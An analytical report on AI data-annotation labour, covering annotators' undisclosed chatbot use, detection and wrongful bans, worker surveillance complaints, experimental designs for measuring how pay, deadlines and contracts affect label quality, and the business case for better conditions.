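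A detector that finds no chatbot use may also have missed it. Wang, Mamaev and Leckie (2026), in *Towards Detecting AI-Assisted Responses in Online Surveys*, found that existing detectors easily caught simple chatbot use but did little better than chance against AI agents that imitated a whole respondent. A combined test could partly detect the traces these agents left in their behaviour. *Generative Gap Filling* cites reassuring evidence about Prolific, where 98% of participants passed a video check that only 17% of AI agents passed.

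### Which explanation fits best

Xu and Malkin's comparison supports the explanation based on identity checks. Pay per hour was the same on both platforms, but suspected chatbot use was ten times as common on one of them. The comparison doesn't rule out effects of working conditions, because one fairly paid survey can't undo what people have learned from years of low pay or arbitrary rejections on a platform. The survey paid only $1.25, so high pay can't be necessary to attract cheats.

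The spam at Bulba Experts fits all three explanations. A former contractor told Inc. that people had "made so much money", as we would expect if the rates attracted impostors. But nobody checked degrees, and people who were banned could easily return, so impostors would have had little to fear at a lower rate either. Nobody appears to have published a fair test of the effect of high pay, which would offer different rates for the same expert project and count how many applicants had false credentials at each rate.

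Job insecurity alone doesn't explain why Meta's researchers preferred Mercor, because work there is insecure too. Mercor cancelled Katya's first project within days, and Bianet's *Humans in the machine* (2026) describes precarious work across the better-paid platforms, including Mercor and Surge. Annotators in insecure jobs can therefore still produce data that demanding clients prefer, perhaps because these vendors choose annotators more carefully or pay enough to attract better ones.

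Poor conditions on Scale's platform Outlier could still make cheating more attractive. *Sfruttati e sorvegliati* (Carrer, 2026) describes a report based on 35 interviews by DiPLab, a group that studies platform work, and the technical collective Reversing.Works. Annotators typically had about 20 minutes per task and received half pay if they took longer. They competed for batches of tasks and earned nothing while waiting for the next one. Advertised pay was up to $30–40 an hour, but interviewees earned an average of about €1,200 a month, roughly 30% less than the cost of living.

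Under a rule like that, an annotator who spends 25 minutes properly checking a €10 answer gets only €5. One annotator, Clara, told IrpiMedia that she finished each task as fast as she could because others would otherwise take the work. She did not describe cheating, and neither her account nor the interviews measured answer quality.

### What the client loses

Chatbot-written answers can look better than human ones. In the 2023 study on Prolific, the summaries that the software attributed to chatbots kept 40% of the important keywords, compared with 31% for the others. A client who graded them one at a time would probably be satisfied with them. Veselovsky and colleagues warn against treating all chatbot use as cheating, and an annotator who uses a chatbot to correct grammar may still have made the judgment themselves.

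The loss is easier to see when many answers are compared. The chatbot summaries were much more alike than the human ones. Xu and Malkin found that suspected chatbot users raised more points about drones but expressed them in more similar ways. About 30% of the other participants wanted drone operators to delete their data, compared with 11% of the suspected chatbot users. A company that based its privacy policy on the chatbot answers would underestimate how many people want deletion.

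Pooling annotators' votes can make this worse. If five annotators ask the same chatbot which of two answers is better, their votes together provide little more information than one vote, but the client sees strong agreement. If the client hired them to find that chatbot's mistakes, the chatbot may rate its own errors as correct. The client has then paid human rates for a judgment it could have bought from the chatbot for far less, and wrongly believes the check was independent.

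Training on such data may also make the next model's writing less varied. *Can Crowdsourcing Survive the LLM Era?* (Velutharambath, Falk and colleagues, 2026) cites research on "model collapse", in which models trained on other models' output lose some of the range of human writing. Developers also train on AI-generated data deliberately, but then they can choose the model, check its output and mix it with human data. They can't do this if a vendor has sold them AI-generated answers as human work.

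### Surveillance and identity checks

Records of what annotators type and paste can help a vendor find those who cheat. Xu and Malkin checked responses by hand for signs of chatbot use, and they could identify all the suspected ones from records of copying and pasting together with people's own admissions. They could not confirm which suspicions were right. Speed was a poor guide, since suspected chatbot users typically took about ten minutes to answer the questions and everyone else about six.

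Outlier allegedly collects far more than this. On 27 October 2026, the privacy group noyb filed five complaints against Scale in four European countries, which it describes in *AI training platform Outlier illegally surveils European platform workers* (2026). According to Bot Mutiny's *Noyb Files Five Complaints Against Scale AI Over Alleged Surveillance* (2026), which summarises a Reuters report, up to 19 trackers monitored annotators as they worked. Some recorded keystrokes and mouse movements every few seconds, in enough detail to replay a whole session as a video.

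*Scale AI faces 5 GDPR complaints over tracking of Outlier AI trainers* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the complaints also cover tracking tools from TikTok, LinkedIn and Facebook, and repeated face scans by the verification company Persona. Scale called the claims unfounded and said it discloses its practices and that contributors consent to them. No regulator has ruled on the complaints.

Face scans could stop a banned annotator from returning under another name, which was one of the problems at Bulba Experts. They can't show that an annotator has a physics degree or prevent the annotator from opening a chatbot on another device. Advertising trackers have no obvious use against spam. Nobody has published evidence that Outlier's data improved after it introduced these checks, or counted how many honest annotators left because of them.

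### Bans that catch honest annotators

Scale also took much cruder measures against spam in its Google work. According to Landymore, internal memos called for rejecting or removing annotators from certain countries, including Egypt, Kenya, Pakistan and Venezuela. Banning a whole country also excludes its honest annotators. Managers also recommended checking submissions with ZeroGPT, a tool for detecting ChatGPT's writing. In 2023, Veselovsky and colleagues tested a different detector, GPTZero, on ten ChatGPT summaries, and it detected only six.

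Even a much better detector would wrongly flag many people. Suppose 50 of a vendor's 1,000 annotators use chatbots, and a detector catches 90% of them while wrongly flagging 5% of the rest. It flags 45 chatbot users and about 48 honest annotators. If the vendor bans everyone flagged, more than half of those banned are honest. Checking every task increases each annotator's risk of being wrongly flagged. If the chance of a false alarm is 1% per task, an honest annotator has about a 39% chance of at least one in 50 tasks.

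Some researchers already penalize people for suspected chatbot use on uncertain evidence. Velutharambath and colleagues surveyed 155 researchers between August 2025 and March 2026. Of the 100 who had collected written answers through crowdsourcing, 44 had noticed chatbot use. About 39% of those 44 rejected the work, and the same share blocked the people who submitted it. To identify chatbot use, they most often relied on a writing style that resembled AI and on unusually fast completion. The survey doesn't show how many of the people penalized were honest, and vendors don't publish figures on wrongful bans.

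Blocking chatbots can also leave a client with a different kind of bad data, because it doesn't give workers a reason to do the work themselves. When Xu and Malkin disabled copying and pasting on Mechanical Turk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used chatbots. In another check, 29.4% gave useless answers, such as "yes" to an open question or "traffic jam" to one about data policies.

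Asking people not to use AI may work better where most of them are honest. In the 2023 study on Prolific, a direct request combined with showing the text as an image cut estimated chatbot use from 27.6% to 15.9%. In 2025, Xu and Malkin suspected four of 50 people on Prolific of using AI, and none of another 50 whom they had asked not to. That difference could easily be chance, but a request takes almost no effort and doesn't put an honest annotator's account at risk.

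## Why the effect of conditions is hard to measure

Suppose a vendor runs two projects, one paying $15 an hour and the other $30. Labels are 78% accurate on the first and 88% accurate on the second. The higher pay may have led people to take more care, or the $30 job may have attracted better annotators. The second project probably also has different tasks, a different manager and a looser deadline.

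### Who takes the job

Hettiachchi and colleagues point out that pay helps determine who does annotation work. A higher rate can therefore change the labels by attracting different annotators, even if no individual annotator works differently.

A vendor could separate pay's effect on who takes the job from its effect on how well they work by advertising the same job at $15 to some people and $30 to others, chosen at random. It would then raise the pay of a random half of the people recruited at $15.

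| Advertised rate | Rate paid | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| $15 | $15 | 78% |
| $15 | $30 | 80% |
| $30 | $30 | 88% |

In this example, the raise itself adds two points and recruiting different people adds eight. A client that doubled its current team's pay would therefore gain only two of the ten points it would gain by hiring a new team at the higher rate.

Selection can also bias the comparison after recruitment. For example, a tight deadline may seem to improve the work because it makes the least accurate annotators quit. Researchers can reduce this problem by giving a paid final test to those who quit as well, so that the comparison still covers everyone who started.

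### Conditions that come together

Pidoux and colleagues found short contracts, wages below the national average and routine overwork across the companies and countries in their African survey. When these conditions occur together, it is hard to tell which of them affects data quality. Suppose ten vendors pay well, allow plenty of time and offer annual contracts, while ten others do none of these things. Even with a million labels from each vendor, a researcher couldn't separate the effect of pay from that of time or job security.

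Vendors that pay well but rush their annotators would help separate the effect of pay from the effect of time pressure. Scale's platform Outlier comes fairly close, but it may differ from other platforms in other ways, and any poor data from it could also come from annotators using chatbots.

The effect of one condition may also depend on another. An annotator who is paid more still can't look up a medicine if the deadline leaves no time, and one who is given more time may not use it if a piece rate still rewards hurrying. A study that changed only pay or only the deadline could find almost no effect, even if changing both would help a lot.

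Bundling is less of a problem for a client choosing between vendors, since the client buys the whole bundle anyway. But a vendor that can afford only one improvement needs to know which one works.

### Labels with no right answer

In a 2022 RLHF project, Anthropic let annotators decide for themselves what "helpful" and "harmless" meant. According to *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (2026), the company didn't filter them by how often they agreed, and banned only a few whose work was very poor. If Anthropic had doubled the pay of half these annotators and they had started to prefer more cautious answers, no one could have told from the labels alone whether their judgment had improved.

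Researchers often use experts' answers instead. For Hettiachchi and colleagues' study, two of the researchers labelled 14,000 tweets, and a third, a specialist in discrimination and media law, reviewed the labels and made the final decisions. The team tested annotators on 140 of the tweets, but warned that even these labels weren't the ground truth. An annotator who took extra time and noticed an insult the experts missed would lose marks on such a test.

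Annotators may have no settled opinion on some questions. Ghafouri and colleagues call their answers to such questions "non-attitudes". Better pay might encourage an annotator to form an opinion, but it can't make a non-attitude more accurate, because there is no opinion for the answer to match. A study that used many such questions might therefore find no effect of pay, even if pay strongly affected how well annotators check facts.

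### What research papers disclose

Thousands of published datasets could provide evidence if their creators reported how annotators had worked. *"Garbage In, Garbage Out" Revisited* (Geiger, Cope and colleagues, 2021) checked a random sample of 200 machine-learning papers from across the sciences, published between 2013 and 2018. Forty-five had collected new labels from people. Of these, 31 gave no information about compensation, ten had authors who did the labelling themselves, and four used unpaid labellers, so none of the 45 reported paying labellers money. Thirty-eight gave no details of training, and 19 didn't say who had done the labelling.

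*Analyzing Dataset Annotation Quality Management in the Wild* covers 591 papers that introduced text datasets, of which 314 used people to annotate or check the data. Only 55 reported training annotators and 13 mentioned an extra financial incentive, while 157 described no method of selecting, training or motivating them. The review rated quality management as subpar in about 30% of cases and notes that few studies have measured how much the recommended methods improve quality.

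The newest large audit, *Who Annotates in NLP?* (Kunilovskaya, Bhatia and colleagues, 2026), shows some progress. It used an AI model to extract details of 2,667 annotation tasks from 1,603 papers on language processing.

| Share of annotation tasks | 2018–2021 | 2022–2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Paper doesn't mention pay | 62.5% | 36.7% |
| Paper gives a specific rate or amount | 18.1% | 31.8% |
| Paper reports training annotators | 12.9% | 21.0% |
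| Paper provides usable guidelines | 20.1% | 39.8% |

In 2022 the field's main conferences introduced a checklist with questions for authors about annotation. Kunilovskaya and colleagues found no clear evidence that it caused a large immediate improvement in reporting, because reporting was already improving before the checklist and improved more slowly afterwards. Their figures may overstate how well papers report annotation, because they searched for papers whose titles or abstracts mentioned terms such as "annotator". None of the 26 kinds of information they recorded covers deadlines, contract length or turnover.

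Better reporting alone wouldn't reveal the effect of pay. Across both periods, papers gave a specific amount of pay for 744 of the 2,667 tasks. If a researcher compared those amounts with agreement between annotators, higher pay could appear to make labels worse. Radiologists, for example, earn more than people who label dogs, but they may disagree more because fractures are harder to see.

### What companies disclose

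Companies reveal even less about commercial training data. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) scored 13 AI developers on 100 disclosure criteria. Twelve cover how a developer acquires its data, including one on the pay, location and protections of the people who produce it. IBM met all 12, Anthropic met three and OpenAI met one, while Mistral, Midjourney and xAI met none.

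Even IBM's perfect score doesn't give researchers the data they need, because the index doesn't cover annotators' turnover or error rates. Labour scores can also rise without developers revealing more about annotators' pay. In *The 2024 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2024), the average labour score rose from 17% to 50%, largely because more developers said they used no outside annotators. Among those that disclosed using them, only Stability AI revealed the annotators' wages.

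Developers' technical reports seldom describe annotators' working conditions in detail. *Decoding Alignment* (2025) found that Google's reports on its early Gemini models described the training and screening of annotators only in broad terms, such as by stating that data collection met the company's best practices. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* says that professional workforces now produce the preference data for the most popular models. It lists as open questions what influence these workers' workplaces have and how repetitive labelling affects their preferences.

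Vendors have a commercial reason to keep each project's error rates secret. Clients could use the figures to demand discounts, and competitors could use them in sales pitches.

### Short experiments and long jobs

Most of the pay experiments lasted an hour or less, but many annotators work full time for months under a manager. A bonus may have less effect once it becomes routine, so a short experiment could exaggerate its value. Tiredness, distress and fear of dismissal can build up over weeks, so the same experiment could also understate the harm from bad conditions.

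A manager can explain a confusing guideline or pressure annotators to skip checks, but a platform's software may do neither. Platform annotators can also leave an experiment after five minutes and lose very little, while someone who walks out of a full-time job may be unable to pay rent.

Pay is hard to compare across countries too. AWU-CWA and TechEquity found a US median of $15 an hour, at which a $1 bonus is worth four minutes' work. At the Egyptian average of $1.22 an hour, it is worth 49 minutes. If the bonus works in an experiment with people from both countries, the whole effect could come from the Egyptians. Researchers can set bonuses in proportion to local earnings and randomise separately within each country, but they first need to know what annotators there normally earn.

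### How many annotators a test needs

Even a well-designed experiment can miss a real effect if it has too few annotators. Suppose accuracy varies between annotators with a standard deviation of 8 percentage points, and better conditions raise the average by 2 points. A common rule of thumb gives the number of annotators needed in each group:

n ≈ 16 × (standard deviation / effect)² = 16 × (8/2)² = 256

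With 256 people per group, the experiment has about an 80% chance of detecting the effect at the usual 5% significance level. Detecting a one-point effect would need four times as many people. The 16 in the sample-size formula is 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)², rounded, where 1.96 comes from the significance level and 0.84 from the 80% chance.

Vendors have millions of labels, but measuring the effect of conditions also requires many annotators. Suppose two groups work under different conditions, and each has ten annotators who label 1,000 items each. A group's 10,000 labels measure the average accuracy of those ten people precisely, but another ten people would have a different average. If the standard deviation of accuracy between annotators is 8 percentage points, the standard error of each group's average is about 8/√10, or 2.5 points, and that of the difference between the groups is about 3.6 points.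 A true effect of 2 points would be too small to detect reliably, and a million more labels from the same 20 people would hardly help.

With accuracy of around 85%, an analyst who treated all 20,000 labels as independent would get a standard error of only about 0.5 points for the difference between the groups. A two-point gap would then look highly significant, although it could easily come from which ten people happened to be in each group.

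Many commercial projects are too small for such a test. OpenAI's WebGPT, for example, had 56 contractors, and a test comparing two groups of 28 could have reliably detected only differences of about six points or more.

Testing everyone's accuracy before the experiment would reduce the number of people needed. In Hata and colleagues' data, knowing a person's early accuracy roughly halved the error in predicting their later accuracy. If the same were true in this experiment, each group would need about 64 people, a quarter as many. The tasks in Hata's data were simple, though, and early scores may predict later accuracy less well on harder work.

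Changing conditions for whole teams increases the number of people a study needs, because people with the same manager tend to work alike. With teams of 20 and a correlation of 0.1 between teammates' accuracy, each group in the study needs 1 + 19 × 0.1 = 2.9 times as many people, or about 740. Randomising individuals takes fewer people, but teammates on different rates may compare their pay, as annotators did in Mao and colleagues' pilot.

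### The study that would answer the question

A large vendor could run a convincing experiment on its own projects.

1. It recruits everyone through the same advertisement, on the same terms, and tests their accuracy.
2. It randomly assigns each person a form of pay (piece rate or an hourly wage that yields the same average earnings), a deadline (the usual one or twice as long) and a contract (one month or a year). Making the three assignments independently produces eight combinations, so the effects of pay, time and security can be separated.
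3. All the groups work for several months with the same guideline, software and mix of prompts. The vendor records who leaves and why.
4. Researchers train separate reward models on equal numbers of labels from each group, then use each reward model to train a copy of the same chatbot.
5. Experts with plenty of time compare the chatbots' answers without knowing which group's labels produced them. They check facts, and look for flattery and padding as well as overall quality.

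Small groups of annotators also make it hard to compare the models trained on their data. If researchers train one reward model per group, a difference between two models may come from a few unusual annotators rather than from working conditions. To check, researchers could divide each group into, say, ten sets of people and train a model on each set's data. If models from the same group differ as much as models from different groups, the experiment hasn't shown an effect of conditions.

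A vendor could choose at random which annotators get longer deadlines and contracts first, so nobody would need to work under worse conditions than usual.

Researchers have already done several parts of this study separately.

| Part | Closest existing work | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Random form of pay | Mao and colleagues | Months of ordinary work |
| Fixed recruitment | Ho and colleagues | Annotators employed by a vendor |
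| Random time limits | Lim and colleagues | Larger groups and longer texts |
| Random contract length | No published experiment found | The whole test |
| Separate reward models | The Skywork-Reward-V2 project | Different pay, deadlines or contracts |

OpenAI's two summarising projects can't fill the last gap, because too many things changed between them.

### Natural experiments

Sometimes a condition changes for reasons unrelated to annotators' skill, and researchers can compare the same people's work before and after. Frakes and Wasserman did this with examiners at the US patent office, whose time allowances change when they are promoted. An annotation vendor's records could support similar studies.

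A rise in the minimum wage might increase pay at a vendor's office in one state but not at its office in another. Suppose accuracy rises from 84% to 87% in the first office and from 84% to 86% in the second. The extra one point is an estimate of the effect of pay, provided accuracy would otherwise have changed by the same amount in both offices. Researchers should follow only annotators who worked there before the rise, since the higher wage may attract new applicants. This method wouldn't work for contractors whom the minimum wage doesn't cover.

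Exchange rates could provide another test. If a country's currency loses a third of its value against the dollar, annotators paid in dollars suddenly earn 50% more in local currency, while the task and the client stay the same. Prices usually rise too, so their purchasing power rises by less, and the gain may not last.

Researchers could use cut-off scores to measure the effect of job security. If a vendor offers annual contracts to everyone who scores at least 90% on a test, people who scored 89% should be almost as skilled as those who scored 90%, but they don't get the contract. Comparing the quality of the two groups' later work would estimate the effect of security on people near the cut-off, though a vendor would need many such people to detect a two-point difference.

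Clients can test the effect of conditions themselves. Pidoux and colleagues cite research suggesting that outsourcing firms can improve conditions when clients demand it. A client could ask for longer deadlines at a randomly chosen half of a vendor's sites, then compare the labels from the two halves without waiting for the vendor to publish anything.

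## Whether better conditions pay for themselves

Better conditions pay for themselves on a project if they cost less than they save on relabelling, checking, recruitment and model failures. For example, a client that gives half of its annotators longer deadlines might find that their accuracy rises from 84% to 86%. It would then have to decide whether the two-point gain saves more money than the longer deadlines cost.

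### The break-even formula

The comparison is easiest to make per label:

- C is the extra cost of better conditions.
- E is the fall in the share of labels that are wrong.
- d is the share of wrong labels that checks catch, and R is the cost of redoing one.
- L is the cost of a wrong label that nobody catches.
- S is the saving on recruitment and checking.

Better conditions pay for themselves if

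C < E × (dR + (1 − d)L) + S.

Suppose better conditions add 4 cents to a 10-cent label, checks catch half the errors, redoing a label costs 20 cents, and S is zero. The result then depends on E and L.

| Fall in wrong labels | Better conditions pay if an undetected error costs more than |
|---|---|
| 1 point | $7.80 |
| 5 points | $1.40 |
| 10 points | $0.60 |

Developers seldom know L, the cost of an error. One mislabelled dog among a million photographs probably costs less than a cent, because scattered mistakes have little effect on training. A wrong answer in a medical test set could cost more, because it could lead a developer to release a faulty model. L is also higher for errors that many annotators share.

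Recruitment savings are easier to estimate, and for simple work they are small. Suppose 40 of a vendor's 100 annotators leave each year and each replacement costs $500. If everyone works 2,000 hours a year, cutting departures to 30 saves $5,000 a year, or 2.5 cents per hour worked, which won't fund much of a raise. If each replacement were a specialist who cost $10,000 to find and train, the saving would be 50 cents an hour.

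### What clear rules and a bonus cost

Laux and colleagues timed annotators as they judged photographs of building entrances. Those with clear rules took 2.95 seconds per photograph and got 85.6% right, while those with a vague standard took 2.56 seconds and got 74.9% right. Each correct label therefore took about the same amount of work, 3.45 seconds with the rules and 3.42 without them. But with the rules, about 14 labels in every 100 were wrong instead of 25. Each error avoided took less than four extra seconds of work, which costs about a penny at £9 an hour.

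This estimate assumes that the answer key, which followed the clear rules, is correct. It also leaves out the cost of writing the rules, which Laux and colleagues didn't measure. If writing them cost £2,000, a client with 100,000 photographs would pay about 19p per error avoided, and a client with 1,000 would pay almost £19.

Someone also has to pay for the extra time that a better guideline requires. Laux and colleagues note that a client could avoid this cost by paying per image. The annotators would then bear it, because taking 15% longer over each image at the same piece rate cuts their hourly earnings by 13%.

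The accuracy bonus was much more expensive. Annotators who could earn it took 3.14 seconds per photograph instead of 2.47, and their accuracy was 1.9 percentage points higher. Each correct label therefore took 24% more labour. The bonus comes on top of that and, according to Laux and colleagues, adds two-thirds to base pay. If everyone had earned the £3 bonus, the client would have paid about £1.58 for each error avoided. Laux and colleagues acknowledge that a smaller bonus might have worked as well.

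Costs were lower in the proofreading experiment by Ho and colleagues. An accuracy bonus raised average pay by 47 cents, and workers found 1.3 more spelling mistakes, at a cost of 36 cents per additional mistake. An unconditional extra dollar cost 77 cents per additional mistake. Hiring a second proofreader at the original 50 cents would have cost less per mistake than either if that person had found just two mistakes that the first had missed. Employers can often hire a second worker instead of raising pay, and on simple tasks this will often be the better value.

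### What hourly pay costs

When Mao and colleagues had workers search graphs for signs of planets, paying by the minute made the labels about 40% more expensive than paying per graph, but raised precision by about five points and recall by four.

To compare this with buying two cheaper labels per graph, suppose 100 graphs each contain one real dip. For the two-label figures, suppose also that the annotators work independently and never make the same false mark.

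| What the client buys | Cost | Dips found | False marks |
|---|---|---|---|
| One label, paid by the minute | $4.62 | 50 | 20 |
| One label, paid per graph | $3.31 | 45 | 23 |
| Two labels, paid per graph, keeping every mark | $6.62 | 70 | 47 |
| Two labels, paid per graph, keeping only shared marks | $6.62 | 21 | 0 |

Keeping every mark from both annotators costs $2 more than paying one annotator by the minute, and finds 20 more dips but adds 27 more false marks. The real gain would be smaller, because both annotators would tend to miss the same faint dips. Whether the gain is worth it depends on whether the client minds a missed planet more than a false alarm.

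A client with a limited budget and many unlabeled graphs could instead pay for more labels at the piece rate. For $4.62, the client would get labels for 140 graphs, in which annotators would find about 63 dips and make 33 false marks. The telescope that supplied these graphs watched more than 160,000 stars, so many more graphs were available. A hospital with only 100 scans doesn't have this option, so accuracy on each scan matters more.

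Mao and colleagues' result supports the business case for not hurrying annotators, but it isn't evidence for raising their pay. The client paid more per graph for the better labels because the annotators who produced them spent longer on each graph. Those annotators earned less per hour than the ones paid per graph.

### What vendors claim

Vendors could estimate most of the terms in the formula from their own records. What they publish is mostly advice and advertising.

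Mercor's *Incentive Structures*, a guide for clients, recommends paying annotators by the hour, at least at the start of a project. Mercor argues that people on piece rates take shortcuts and skip long or difficult tasks, so the finished dataset contains too many easy ones. An accuracy score wouldn't reveal that imbalance, because every label could be right. Piece rates also need recalculating whenever the instructions change, which Mercor expects to happen within a month. *Best Practices for Managing Data Annotation Projects* (2020) gives similar but more cautious advice about paying vendors, saying that a price per item may encourage speed and a flat rate with quality targets may encourage better work.

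Mercor argues that a 10% saving on each training example is trivial compared with the cost of retraining a model because the data was bad. Whether the saving is worthwhile depends on how much the cheaper terms raise the chance of retraining. Suppose a developer buys 100,000 examples at $20 each and retraining would cost $1 million. The 10% saving is $200,000, so the developer loses money on average only if the cheaper terms raise the chance of retraining by more than 20 percentage points. Mercor gives no figures for that increase.

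Mercor charges clients a percentage of what annotators earn, so it makes more money when pay is higher. It admits that vendors who charge this way may recommend overqualified people. Its advice also covers only the form of pay. It recommends hiring annotators as independent contractors because projects vary unpredictably in length. Contractors don't get the health insurance or paid leave that employees often do.

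CloudFactory, which sells the work of managed teams, promotes a 2019 comparison by the software company Hivemind. In a sponsored article, CloudFactory reports that people on a crowdsourcing platform miscopied at least one of three numbers in 7% of documents. Doubling their pay cut this to just under 5%. The managed team, which CloudFactory supplied, made mistakes in 0.4%. CloudFactory also advertises a finding about how hourly pay affects quality on its download page for the study, *Crowd vs. Managed Team*, but gives no number there.

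Doubling the pay was probably a poor use of the money. For roughly the same price, the client could have had two people copy each document and called in a third whenever they disagreed. If people's errors are independent, about one document in seven would need a third person, and fewer than 1.5% would end up wrong.

CloudFactory says in *3 hidden costs of crowdsourcing for data labeling* that buying several labels per item costs at least 200% more than getting the label right the first time. Three labels do cost 200% more than one if the price per label is the same, but a managed team may charge more per label. The 0.4% error rate is still impressive. It could come from better pay, but also from training, supervision or choosing better people.

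Some vendors practise impact sourcing, which means giving outsourced work to people with few other job opportunities. Everest Group's *The Case for Impact Sourcing* (2014) reports that turnover among these workers was 15–40% lower than among other outsourcing staff. Although the report favours impact sourcing, it describes the workers' performance only as "comparable" and doesn't claim better quality. Most of the work was in areas like call centres and data entry, and it was done well before the current AI industry emerged.

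The Rockefeller Foundation, which promoted impact sourcing, funded the research to produce a "fact-based business case that substantiates the benefits", according to Everest Group's *Impact Sourcing Interview with Raman Roy Chairman and Managing Director Quatrro*. Some of those benefits come from paying less. The Rockefeller Foundation reports that in India, clients saved 35–40%, mainly because staff and offices cost less in small towns and rural areas. Everest Group also lists a lack of better jobs among the reasons people stayed, so low turnover can save a vendor money without being a sign of good conditions.

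Sama, one of the pioneers of impact sourcing, has told clients that putting people first leads to "greater care, consistency, and trust". It has published accuracy figures for individual projects, such as 97.8% for a company that works out shoe sizes from foot scans, but without a comparison group. Its conditions were also worse than that claim suggests. Fairwork (2025), a research project that scores employers on pay, conditions, contracts, management and representation, gave Sama three points out of ten. A client who compared Sama's labels with another vendor's would therefore have learned little about the effect of good conditions.

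### The closest thing to an independent test

Rädsch, Reinke and colleagues (2024), in *Quality Assured*, had four annotation companies and people on Mechanical Turk outline instruments in the same surgical images. The companies didn't know they were in an experiment. About 20% of the images from Mechanical Turk had spam annotations, and none of the companies' did. The share of images without severe errors was more than twice as high for the companies, which charged between 24.5% and 81.5% of what the Mechanical Turk labels cost.

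The researchers had checked that all four companies followed guidelines on good working conditions, so decent conditions are clearly compatible with good data at a low price. The study does not show that the conditions caused this result, because no company with poor conditions took part for comparison. The companies' small teams and experienced supervisors may also have contributed.

In the experiment, an experienced reviewer at each company checked every image and corrected it where necessary. When annotators had the longer instructions, this review raised the median overlap score by less than 2% at two companies and didn't change it at the other two. Giving annotators better instructions, with pictures, helped far more. Reviewers were more likely to improve images with dark or overlapping objects, so a client could limit review to difficult images and spend the savings on better instructions.

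The German research network Helmholtz Imaging and two people then working at the company understand.ai funded part of this research. Mao and colleagues began their study during an internship at Microsoft Research, and the US National Science Foundation later supported it. Laux and colleagues work at universities and research institutes. None of these studies was a vendor's advertisement. They support better instructions much more strongly than higher pay.

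### Who pays and who gains

Even when better conditions save more than they cost, the vendor usually pays for them and the developer gets the savings. Suppose better conditions cost a vendor 4 cents a label and save the developer 7 cents. Raising the price by 5 cents a label would leave both better off. But the developer has to agree to the price before seeing the labels, and a competitor can promise the same quality without spending the 4 cents.

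Muldoon, Cant and colleagues (2023) did fieldwork at Sama's offices in Kenya and Uganda. In *The poverty of ethical AI*, they argue that a small difference in unit cost can move a contract to the other side of the world, so a vendor that offers longer contracts or higher wages becomes less competitive. They think clients or the law have to set minimum standards for both.

Contracts can solve part of the problem. Under Mercor's pricing, the client agrees to the annotators' pay and covers it directly, so a raise doesn't come out of the vendor's margin. Fairwork runs a certification scheme that encourages developers to write labour standards into their agreements with suppliers. If every bidder has to meet the same standard, none can win the contract by ignoring it.

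Annotators can also bear costs through unpaid time. Fairwork interviewed 32 current and recent Sama workers, whom it found partly through unions and social media because Sama didn't allow a company-wide survey. Some said that correcting rejected work could fall outside their paid hours. Others had waited without wages on the "bench" between contracts. Meanwhile, Sama's *Avoid Launch Delays With Scalable Data Annotation* offered clients "scale without the rework". After Fairwork raised the issue of unpaid corrections, Sama changed its overtime policy to count them as paid time.

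Unpaid corrections distort the business case for better conditions. If annotators fix mistakes for free, R is close to zero for the vendor, which then has little financial reason to prevent the mistakes. The corrections still take annotators' time, but that time doesn't appear in any budget.

A developer can also limit improvements to the workers for whom they are profitable. It might offer a scarce medical specialist more money and a relaxed deadline but change nothing for the people who draw boxes around cars. The formula somewhat favors raises for the lowest paid, because those raises cost little. Laux and colleagues point out that a two-thirds raise for someone on less than $2 an hour costs little more than a dollar an hour. At 90 labels an hour, that is about 1.5 cents a label. If the raise prevented one error in every 100 labels, it would pay for itself when an error cost more than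 about $1.50. If it prevented none, the developer would have no commercial reason to offer it.

### When a model is cheaper

The developer may not need to pay human annotators at all. *Are LLMs Better than Reported?* (2024) estimated that labels from a language model cost 100 to 1,000 times less than human ones. Agreement among the study's Mechanical Turk annotators was barely better than chance, with a kappa of only 0.07. More experienced annotators did better but still fell short of the models.

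At the smaller of those ratios, a human label costs 10 cents and a model's label costs a tenth of a cent. If the person is right five percentage points more often than the model, the human label is worth buying only when an error costs more than $1.98. If the two are equally accurate, the human label isn't worth the extra money, however much an error costs.

Later evidence is more favourable to human annotators, provided they have good support. In the Skywork-Reward-V2 project, Liu and colleagues filtered preference comparisons in different ways and trained a reward model on each result. Filtering by AI judges alone improved the model's average score by 0.1 points, and filtering by annotators improved it by 2.3. In the project's other test, annotators without guidelines or tools helped much less than well-supported ones, so annotators without that support are the easiest to replace. The AI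 judges in this project date from 2025 or earlier, and current ones would probably do better.

The project also guided its AI judges by showing them similar comparisons that annotators had already checked, which raised the reward model's score by 0.9 points over AI judging without examples. The team then applied the method to millions more comparisons with no further human work. A mistake in one human label can now affect many machine-made ones, so a developer that buys fewer human labels and uses them this way has a stronger reason to pay for careful work on each, although its total spending on annotators may still fall.

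### Which measures the quality case covers

Clear rules are the improvement most likely to pay for themselves. A client pays for them once, they can remove errors that nearly every annotator makes, and in Laux and colleagues' experiment they barely changed the labour needed for a correct label. Pictures are about as likely to pay for themselves in tasks like outlining surgical instruments.

Paid training can also pay for itself on difficult work if annotators stay long enough to use it. Suppose four hours of training cost $60 per person and reduce the error rate by five percentage points. An annotator who then produces 5,000 labels makes 250 fewer mistakes, which works out to 24 cents per mistake avoided. If the annotator leaves after 500 labels, training prevents only 25 mistakes, at $2.40 each. Training therefore gives clients a reason to offer longer contracts, but only for tasks that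 take time to learn.

Hourly pay and accuracy bonuses are harder to justify in general. Both can improve labels, but a client should compare them with paying for a second label on the same item. They seem most worthwhile when extra care helps, a second annotator would make the same mistake, and errors are expensive.

The case for other measures rests mainly on fairness. During Fairwork's assessment, Sama agreed not to put new mothers on night shifts for at least five months after they return from leave. That change is unlikely to raise scores on gold questions. The same is true of health insurance, sick pay and any part of a living wage beyond what a vendor needs to attract and keep good annotators. Better measurement might reveal a few benefits, such as annotators feeling secure enough to report a bad guideline. Some of Sama's workers told Fairwork that they didn't speak up about problems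 because they feared losing their contracts.

Paying annotators to correct their own mistakes could slightly weaken their incentive to be careful, since they would no longer have to make corrections unpaid. Fairness is a much stronger reason to pay them, especially when an unclear guideline caused the mistake. If the vendor also bills the client for the extra hours, the client learns how much money its unclear guideline costs.
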